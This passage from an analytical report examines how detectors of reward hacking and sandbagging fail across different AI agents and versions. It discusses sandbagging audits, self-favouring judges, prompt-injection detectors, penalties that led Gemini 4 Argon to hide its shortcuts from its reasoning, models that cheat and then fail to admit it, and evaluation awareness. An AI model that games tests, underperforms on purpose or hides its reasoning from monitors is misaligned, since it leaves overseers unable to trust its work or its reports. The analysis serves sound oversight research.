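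Almost half of the gaming runs are by o3, while 97% of the honest ones are by Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. A detector could therefore catch many of the gaming runs, with few false positives, without checking for gaming. Flagging every run not written by those two Claude models would catch 71 of the 98 gaming runs (72%) and wrongly flag only 26 of the 1,014 honest ones (2.6%). Flagging every run without visible reasoning would catch 53 gaming runs (54%) and wrongly flag two honest ones. METR's monitors were general-purpose models that it had not trained on MALT, so they could not have learned such rules from these runs, but a detector trained on them could. The 5% false-positive rate that METR set is also based almost entirely on runs by the two Claude models, and a single reviewed honest run by o3 is too little to estimate how often the monitors would wrongly flag that agent.

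The prompted sandbagging runs are even less varied, since all 1,505 come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose this model because Anthropic's interface exposed its raw reasoning and it followed the instructions to underperform more consistently than DeepSeek and Qwen models. None of the reviewed honest runs are by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a trained detector could separate the two groups perfectly by learning to recognise that model's style. METR's 78% detection rate for sandbagging is therefore mostly a result about one model.

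Deshpande and colleagues also used a single model to write TRACE. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, wrote all 517 sessions, including the user's messages. For each honest session, the model took a particular kind of gaming and wrote a session that didn't contain it but in which a reader would need some effort to rule it out. Because the same model wrote the honest and gaming sessions, a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the author. But the set contains only one model's idea of what gaming looks like. The prompt asked for exploits that emerge gradually and are hard to spot, which may not be how other agents game tests. The engineers who checked the sessions gave them an average realism rating of 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 3, but a session can be realistic without resembling the work of any other agent.

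Evaluators can also fit a detector to one agent when they refine the detector's prompt. An evaluator who sees many false flags on Gemini, which deleted test files after solving the task, might tell the detector to ignore such deletions. The detector would then also clear an agent that deletes a test to avoid failing it.

Thresholds cause a similar problem even if the detector ranks every agent's runs equally well. In this invented example, suspicion scores run from 0 to 10 and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator sets the threshold at 3.6 so that the detector flags 5% of agent C's honest runs.

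| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of honest runs | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of gaming runs | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate at C's threshold | 5% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity at C's threshold | 91% | 44% |
| Sensitivity at the agent's own 5% threshold | 91% | 91% |

The judge gives Agent D's runs lower suspicion scores because of how D writes. An evaluator can't see this from each agent's AUROC, but can see it from D's honest runs, which draw far fewer false flags than expected. The evaluator can therefore notice the shift without any gaming runs by D, and correct it by setting a separate threshold for D. No threshold would help if D's gaming runs had the same average score as its honest ones.

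### How well detectors transfer

The experiment by Quan and colleagues in which they trained a small model on five sources of labelled data and tested it on the sixth is also a partial test of transfer between agents, because a single model wrote each source except MALT. The results differ greatly between sources:

| Source left out | Model that wrote it | AUROC before training | AUROC after training on the others |
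|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic reward hacks by Jozdien | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | Several | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | o4-mini | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Prompts by Matonski | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | GPT-4o | 0.869 | 0.729 |

Training helped on five of the six sources but made the detector considerably worse on School of Reward Hacks, the largest. The detector scored 0.997 on new examples from sources it was trained on, but averaged 0.895 on sources it had not seen. An evaluator who tests a detector on held-out runs from a source it was trained on will therefore probably overestimate how well it works on an unfamiliar one.

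When Quan and colleagues also changed the answer format, even the ranking failed. A detector trained on multiple-choice answers scored 0.999 on other multiple-choice answers but 0.492 on free text, slightly worse than guessing. The same model had scored 0.783 on free text before training.

These results don't prove that the agent's style is the cause, because the sources also differ in other ways. School of Reward Hacks, for example, consists of short answers to prompts that openly describe a flawed scoring rule. A different training method, which rewarded well-judged probabilities, avoided the loss on that source, although its small gain of 0.018 could be chance. The MALT examples are also an unusual selection. MALT has only 126 natural runs with the labels that Quan and colleagues selected, so at least 160 of their 286 positive examples must be runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed instructions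 to sabotage its own work.

The results for untrained judges show that a detector's overall score is a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of run. GPT-5 Nano was the least accurate of the six judges overall, at 75%, because it flagged so many honest responses. On MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long agent runs, it reached 83%, slightly more than the four stronger judges tested on both. Its tendency to give high scores was less of a disadvantage there because the stronger judges missed much more of the gaming in these runs than elsewhere.

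Prompt injection detection offers a clearer example of a detector fitted to the form of its training data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors of such text. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on one benchmark and 2.1% on another. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark.

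PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in a third test, but only as short, separate prompts. When the attacks appeared inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack therefore did not help PIGuard detect it in a new form. Similarly, a gaming detector trained on the way one agent hard-codes answers may miss hard-coding by another agent that arranges its code differently.

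### One behaviour with different traces

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partner organisations. A red team trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to distinguish them from harmless models. Sandbagging differs from gaming, but an evaluator who searches transcripts for either one faces the same problem.

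In a trial round, the red team made two sandbagging models, Tarun and Beren, from Llama 3.3 70B. It trained Tarun on code from a model told to make plausible mistakes, and Beren on the real mistakes of weaker models. The blue team used a search tool based on a language model to look for deliberately wrong answers. On a coding benchmark, the tool found six in Tarun's transcripts and none in those of a harmless reference model. Tarun's programs stopped loops one item early, dropped the last row of a table, and rounded to one decimal place where the task required two. The blue team put the probability that Tarun was sandbagging at 91%. It settled on 49% for Beren, because most of Beren's errors were ones that a weaker model would really make.

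The number of search hits alone would have been a poor guide. Davor, a harmless and unmodified model, had the most hits, at 73. Tarun had 13 hits on hacking tasks, where it did not underperform, and only six on the coding tasks, where it did.

For the final round, the red team trained the same Llama model to reproduce the probabilities that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B assigns to each next word. The resulting model, Cedar, solved 31% of the hacking tasks by default and 58% with the password. After up to 160 hours of work, the blue team put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%, and Cedar was the only model the team was confident should be deployed. The team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models, though Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its figures because a successful detection required at least 90%.

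Some of the false alarms came from verbal habits. The red team had trained one harmless model to overuse double negatives and another to switch languages in the middle of its reasoning. Double negatives also misled the team's probes, detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. The language-switching model's probe scores looked high compared with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

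The blue team did better once it could train the models. When it trained Cedar on a single correct example from a test, Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was deliberately underperforming to 96%. This method doesn't depend on how a model phrases its mistakes, but it can produce false alarms, since one harmless model improved by ten percentage points on a science test.

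The audit, with ten models and one blue team, is too small to estimate the sensitivity of transcript search. The red team also trained its models to escape detection, which ordinary developers don't do. But Tarun, Beren and Cedar all started as the same model and all underperformed on purpose, and only Tarun left clear traces. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a detector that worked on one version of a model will work on another.

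### When the judge and the agent are related

If agents have recognisable styles, a judge might be lenient towards its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own. They compared three arrangements:

- The model produces an action and rates it in the same reply.
- The action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
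- The action appears in the user's message in a new conversation, so nothing in the layout suggests that the model wrote it.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each was to be correct. The benchmark's tests determined which fixes worked. GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix appeared as an earlier reply, and 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings of failing fixes rose more than those of working ones, so the bias was largest for the fixes a detector most needs to catch.

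If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the detector catches about 54% of failing fixes at a 5% false-positive rate, down from about 95%.

In one setting, models were also five times as likely to approve an unsafe change to a program when it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently improve these judgements.

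The bias occurred mainly when the model had actually written the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the two layouts that presented them as Claude Sonnet 4's own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitoring system on another model's work may therefore miss the problem. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the action typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

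In agent evaluations, the judge usually reads a saved transcript in a new conversation, where the bias is weak. The bias is a greater risk when an evaluator saves money by asking the agent itself, at the end of a run, whether it cheated. The experiments used short interactions, so the size of the effect after hours of agent work is unknown.

A judge may still show some kinds of favouritism in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 recognised and preferred its own text, and in which models preferred the output of related models. That work concerns which of several answers a judge prefers, so it doesn't measure missed gaming. In TRACE, Claude Opus 4.5 had very low sensitivity as a judge, but it had also written all the sessions, so the results don't show whether it would have detected more gaming in another author's sessions.

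The audit by Sediqin and colleagues is a counterexample to the simple claim that a judge favors models from its own developer. Of the five agents on the professional tasks, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found gaming most often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so in 49 of 97 runs, and human reviewers confirmed all 49 verdicts. The counts for the other agents ranged from 10 for Claude Opus 5 to 38 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

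This shows that the judge could flag an agent from its own model family, but not that it caught every case. A test for favouritism would need judges from several families, and runs by several agents that are known to contain gaming. If GPT judges missed more of the GPT agents' gaming than Claude judges did, and the reverse was true for Claude agents, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

### Checking a detector on a new agent

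The most direct check is to measure error rates separately for each agent, but precise estimates require many cases. If a detector caught all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gaming runs in MALT, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to that agent's gaming would still extend down to 59%. If it caught all 44 of o3's gaming runs, the lower limit would be 92%.

A gross failure is much easier to find. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 catches at least seven of ten known cases 99% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 0.05 catches three or more only about 1% of the time. Ten gaming runs by agent B would have been enough to expose the problem in the example at the start of this section. The runs have to be in B's own style, because if another model writes the inserted exploit, the detector may respond to that model's wording. Evaluators can avoid this by planting opportunities and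 letting B exploit them, if people then find the cases without relying on the detector under test.

Such a check can rule out a general failure to detect B's gaming, but the detector may still miss a method absent from the ten cases. A normal false-positive rate on B's honest runs can't replace this check. Liu found that detectors with few false alarms on one agent benchmark usually had few on the other too, but their ranking by detection rate on one benchmark was a poor predictor of their ranking on the other.

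An evaluator who has no gaming runs by the new agent can estimate how well the detector copes with unfamiliar agents by leaving out each known agent in turn, tuning the prompt and threshold on the other agents' runs, and testing on the runs left out. The agent left out must not influence any choice about the detector, and it is safer to leave out closely related agents too. The runs should also cover the same tasks, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences between agents. *Terminal Wrench*, which Quan and colleagues added to their collection after their experiments, is one suitable dataset because it has runs by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on the same kind of command-line task.

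The sample size here is the number of agents, not the number of runs. A detector that works well on each of five agents left out in turn could still fail on up to 45% of similar agents, since a detector with that failure rate would work on all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5). Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 agents, and more if many of them are related. Leaving agents out in turn can show that a detector is fitted to particular agents, but it can't guarantee that the next agent will be like the previous ones.

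Rewording the agent's text tests the influence of language more directly. The evaluator has a model rewrite the text, leaves the actions unchanged, and compares the detector's verdicts on the two versions of each run. If the detector flags 90 of 100 gaming runs before the change and 60 after it, at least 30 of the original flags depended on the wording. The evaluator also needs to reword honest runs, because the detector may be responding to the rewriting itself.

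METR tested its monitors on four rewritten versions of the agents' reasoning: a summary, a vague and terse version, one that mixed languages, and one padded with irrelevant thoughts. The results barely changed, but only 45 of the 98 natural gaming runs contain visible reasoning, and none of o3's do. METR also left code comments and final messages unchanged. When Bercovich and colleagues reworded reasoning in command-line runs, their judge's sensitivity fell from 82% to 62%, so the result from one detector and set of agents doesn't carry over to another. Rewording also can't test whether a detector depends on the order or choice of actions, because those stay the same.

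Detectors that check actions or the state of the system don't depend on how the agent words things. In Kezendirane's experiments, the agent could act only through a simulator, which recorded every action in a log outside the agent's control. If an agent marks an unfinished order as complete, the log contains that action, and a rule that checks for it can't miss it because of an unusual comment or a missing explanation. The rule can still miss a different method with the same effect.

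Agents' habits of action can also affect sensitivity, as much as their wording does. Sediqin and colleagues' detector caught 95% of planted answers that had no source but only 4% of those written by code. It flagged half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and a tenth of Claude Opus 5's. The two agents could have gamed equally often, in about 53% of runs, if GPT-5.6 Sol never used code to write its invented answers and Claude Opus 5 did so five times out of six. There is no evidence that this happened, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

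The same detector found gaming in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passing runs on the professional tasks and in none of its 19 on Terminal-Bench. Sediqin and colleagues note that many Terminal-Bench tasks ask for code, which leaves few answer values to trace, and that their figures don't cover code written only to pass the tests. The agent may have worked honestly on Terminal-Bench, or it may have gamed the tests in a way this detector can't trace. Someone would have to read the code in those 19 runs to find out.

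## When a falling detection rate reflects a change in what the agent shows

A detector's error rates can also change between versions of one agent, because the new version may behave differently. Training can directly cause this change in behavior if it rewards gaming that the detector doesn't flag.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of the old version's runs and people confirm every flag. The new version then attempts the same tasks, and the detector flags none of its 1,000 runs. The new version may game the tests less, or it may game them as often as before in ways the detector no longer recognises. With false flags removed, the detection rate is the prevalence times the sensitivity, so between two versions:

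new rate / old rate = (new prevalence / old prevalence) × (new sensitivity / old sensitivity)

The detector measures only the detection rate, not prevalence and sensitivity separately. A fall from 5% to 2%, for example, could mean that prevalence fell by 60%, that sensitivity fell by 60%, or that each fell by about 37%.

A fall to zero is just as ambiguous. If the detector's sensitivity was 80% on the old version, 6.25% of that version's runs contained gaming. For the new version, 1,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that prevalence times sensitivity is below about 0.3%. The bound on gaming then depends on a sensitivity that nobody has measured yet:

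| Sensitivity to the new version's gaming | 95% upper bound on its prevalence |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37% |
| 40% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 7.5% |

Gaming has fallen by at least 94% if the sensitivity is still 80%, but it may not have fallen at all if the sensitivity is now 4%. Further clean runs would lower every bound in the table but wouldn't show which row applies.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

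*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a period of training at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Counting shortcuts that an agent doesn't mention in its reasoning requires other evidence, such as the commands it ran, the files it changed or the work it submitted. An evaluator who had only the reasoning would have seen the 61% fall but not the unmentioned shortcuts.

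If the 36.4% is a share of all shortcuts taken, the total number of shortcuts fell by 46%. If it is a share of all runs, the change in the total also depends on how many runs contained an openly discussed shortcut beforehand, which the table assumes was 20%.

| | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total | Share visible in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 original shortcuts, before | 88.8 | 11.2 | 100 | 89% |
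| Per 100 original shortcuts, after | 34.6 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 64% |
| Per 100 runs, before | 20.0 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 64% |
| Per 100 runs, after | 7.8 | 36.4 | 44.2 | 18% |

In both halves of the table, a detector that relied on the reasoning would report 61% fewer shortcuts. The true change is a 46% fall in the upper half and a 42% rise in the lower half. If the percentages are shares of runs, the total fell only if more than about 41% of runs had previously contained an openly discussed shortcut. The figures therefore show that the reasoning became a worse guide to the model's behaviour, but they alone don't rule out that the model also took fewer shortcuts.

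Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it does use their findings to repair training environments.

Such repairs can reduce a detector's sensitivity even if the agent doesn't learn to hide its gaming. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain gaming, 60 through loopholes the detector recognises and 40 through others. The developer closes every loophole that produced a flag, and the agent doesn't switch to the remaining ones. Now 40 runs contain gaming and the detector flags none of them. Gaming has fallen by 60%, but the detector's sensitivity has fallen from 60% to zero. Sensitivity can also fall if a developer compares several versions of an agent and releases the one with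 the fewest flags.

Reasoning can also become less informative when training penalises only the final output. The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments that penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had used a certain form of cheating. The models then stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, thezvi suggests that such indirect pressure may partly explain why reasoning is getting harder to monitor, even where developers avoid penalising it directly.

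Some models write little reasoning for a monitor to read. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, and some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that the monitor flagged. Models determine how much reasoning they write for each action, so a new version that writes less could lower a detector's sensitivity. Asking the models afterwards didn't make up for this, because in less than half of cases did a model name its violation and say it was wrong.

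The loss matters because the reasoning is very good evidence when it is present. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a judge that reads a model's reasoning can detect gaming far better than one that sees only the model's actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could monitor OpenAI's o3-mini by reading its reasoning.

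### Experiments on training against a monitor

To find out whether gaming or only its visibility has changed, researchers need to know which answers contain gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three training environments with known loopholes and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn more reward. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its program. In the medical one, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it could invent facts to make a biography look more detailed.

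Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. During training, a monitor checked the model's answers, using either an LLM judge or a probe of the model's internal activity. In the basic setup, the model received a penalty for each flag. The model wrote no reasoning before answering, so these experiments concern what can be detected from its answers and internal activity.

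In the coding environment, most training runs with a basic monitor still ended in gaming. Wong and colleagues count a run as ending in gaming if exploiting answers outnumber correct ones, or if the model hardly produces correct answers any more. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes, with an overall accuracy of 70% or 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

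The rewards help explain why. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. A gaming answer therefore earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if it didn't:

average reward for gaming = 3.5 − 3 × sensitivity

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so their average reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or 1.55. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them, this falls to 1.25. Gaming earns an average of only 0.8 when the monitor's sensitivity is 90%, but it earns more than honest attempts when sensitivity is below 75%. Unlike a monitor with random errors, a real judge has a sensitivity that depends on what the model writes, so training can favour whatever kinds of gaming answer bring it below 75%.

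The judge's mistakes fit this explanation. The gaming answers it missed were more likely to contain text that made the exploit look harmless. One such feature appeared in 5% of gaming answers in unmonitored training and in 29% in training with the judge. But individual features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains much on its own.

With probes, the model first produced gaming answers of a kind that the probe had misjudged from the start. The model's internal activity shifted only after gaming had become common, and this shift made the probe give the same text a lower score. An evaluator who examined only the finished model would miss this order and might attribute all the probe's failures to the shift.

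Gaming did fall in other experiments. Wong and colleagues improved the monitors for the medical and biography environments by flagging more answers, using a more capable judge, and replacing some hard problems with easier ones. With probes, they discarded flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The labels on the answers, rather than the monitor's own verdicts, show how much gaming remained:

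| Environment and monitor | Gaming with the basic monitor | Gaming with the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, judge | Somewhat lower than without a monitor | 23 points lower, down to the level of training without the loophole |
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | 22 points lower, down to the same level |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86 points lower, fully suppressed |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |

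A falling detection rate after training against a monitor can therefore be good news, but it can also mean that the monitor is missing more of the gaming. The biography probe caught 68% of the gaming in its own training data but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged in the experiment. If 10% of answers had contained gaming throughout, the share of answers it correctly flagged would have fallen from 6.8% to about 3%. Such a drop needn't involve evasion, because the new gaming may have differed from the examples the probe was trained on.

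Gaming can also fall while the detector gets worse. In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, gaming never became dominant and the probe's scores didn't drift. When they changed the order of the data, the probe still suppressed gaming, but its scores drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator could conclude from these experiments that gaming had become rarer, but not that the probe would catch it if it returned.

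Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the gaming. The strongest penalties suppressed more of it but made the probes' scores drift further, and in one of the strongest settings, 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Low detection rates therefore need to be read together with success on the real task. Easier problems also reduced gaming. Without a monitor, all the training runs on hard problems ended in gaming, but only 60% of those on easy problems did. Because these runs had no monitor, the reduction can't be a result of learning to avoid one.

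These experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. Larger models might evade monitors in more sophisticated ways, and gaming in ordinary training is more varied and harder to label. The experiments show that both outcomes occur, but not how often each occurs at a large developer.

### Telling less gaming from less visible gaming

Evaluators usually don't know which runs contain gaming, but they can get evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. The simplest check is to read a random sample of the new version's runs. If the new version still gamed 6.25% of its runs, as the old one did in the example above, a sample of 47 runs would contain no gaming less than 5% of the time. At half an hour per run, about 24 hours of reading could therefore rule out an unchanged rate, if the readers recognise gaming when they see it. Detecting a smaller fall would take more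 reading.

A second detector can help show whether gaming has really declined, if nobody used it in training or to choose between versions. If the usual detector's rate fell from 5% to zero, but hidden tests exposed gaming in 4% of the old version's runs and 3.9% of the new version's, gaming has probably become less visible to the usual detector. If the hidden tests' rate also fell almost to zero, a real decline is more likely.

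A second detector that was kept out of training can still miss more gaming if it reads the same evidence in the same way as the first. Wong and colleagues found that, in three of their training runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three other judges, which the model had never trained against, lost 30% to 34% on the same answers. The intervals are wide, from 12% to 48% for one of these judges, but all three exclude zero. If a kept-out judge loses a third of its sensitivity while gaming stays the same, a detection rate of 4% falls to about 2.7%, which looks like a one-third fall in gaming. Hidden tests and records from the host system are safer for this comparison because an explanation in the agent's answer can't change them.

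The evaluator also needs to keep the detector constant. If the judge's model or prompt changed between agent versions, the evaluator can run the current judge on the old agent's saved transcripts. If it flags 5% of those but none of the new ones, the change to the judge doesn't explain the fall.

Recalibrating on the new version measures the detector's sensitivity directly. This requires known gaming runs by that version, which can be scarce if it really games less, so the evaluator may have to plant opportunities to game. As with an unfamiliar agent, a few cases are enough to reveal a very large drop in sensitivity, but detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes roughly 25 cases from each version.

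These cases also have to come from the version under evaluation, not an earlier stage of its training. In the probe experiments, sensitivity changed within a single training run, so a calibration set collected halfway through could be out of date by the end.

### When the agent recognises the test

Even if all these checks show that gaming has fallen, they may show it only for runs in which the agent could tell it was being tested. An agent that behaves differently in tests could have a true gaming rate of zero there and still take similar shortcuts in ordinary work. The detector would then be right about the test runs, and the mistake would be applying its result to other situations.

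Recent models often recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

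A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Without that, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

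This can make a null result much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds no gaming in 1,000 test runs, using a detector with 80% sensitivity, and pessimistically assumes that the agent never games when it suspects a test. Only the other runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

| Runs in which the agent suspects a test | Remaining runs | 95% upper bound on gaming when it suspects nothing |
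|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.7% |
| 96% | 40 | 9% |

The percentages come from alignment tests, so they are only illustrative for coding or hacking benchmarks. The true shares could also be higher than measured. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

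An agent that suspects it is being tested could game more, if it cares less about shortcuts when it believes that nothing real is at stake. A clean set of tests would then be stronger evidence about ordinary use, so it may be much too pessimistic to assume that suspicion always prevents gaming. For Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi finds that the model's recognition of tests has increased considerably but sees evidence in both directions about the effect of this.

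More realistic tests can reduce this uncertainty. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks in real codebases from internal alignment research, chosen to resemble how AI is used internally. The tasks give a misaligned model realistic opportunities to misbehave, such as by tampering with a safeguard, without any vulnerability planted by researchers. To study gaming, an evaluator could compare how often an agent takes shortcuts in tasks like these and in an obvious benchmark. But ordinary work often has no official solution or hidden tests, so people would have to read more of the runs to find the shortcuts.
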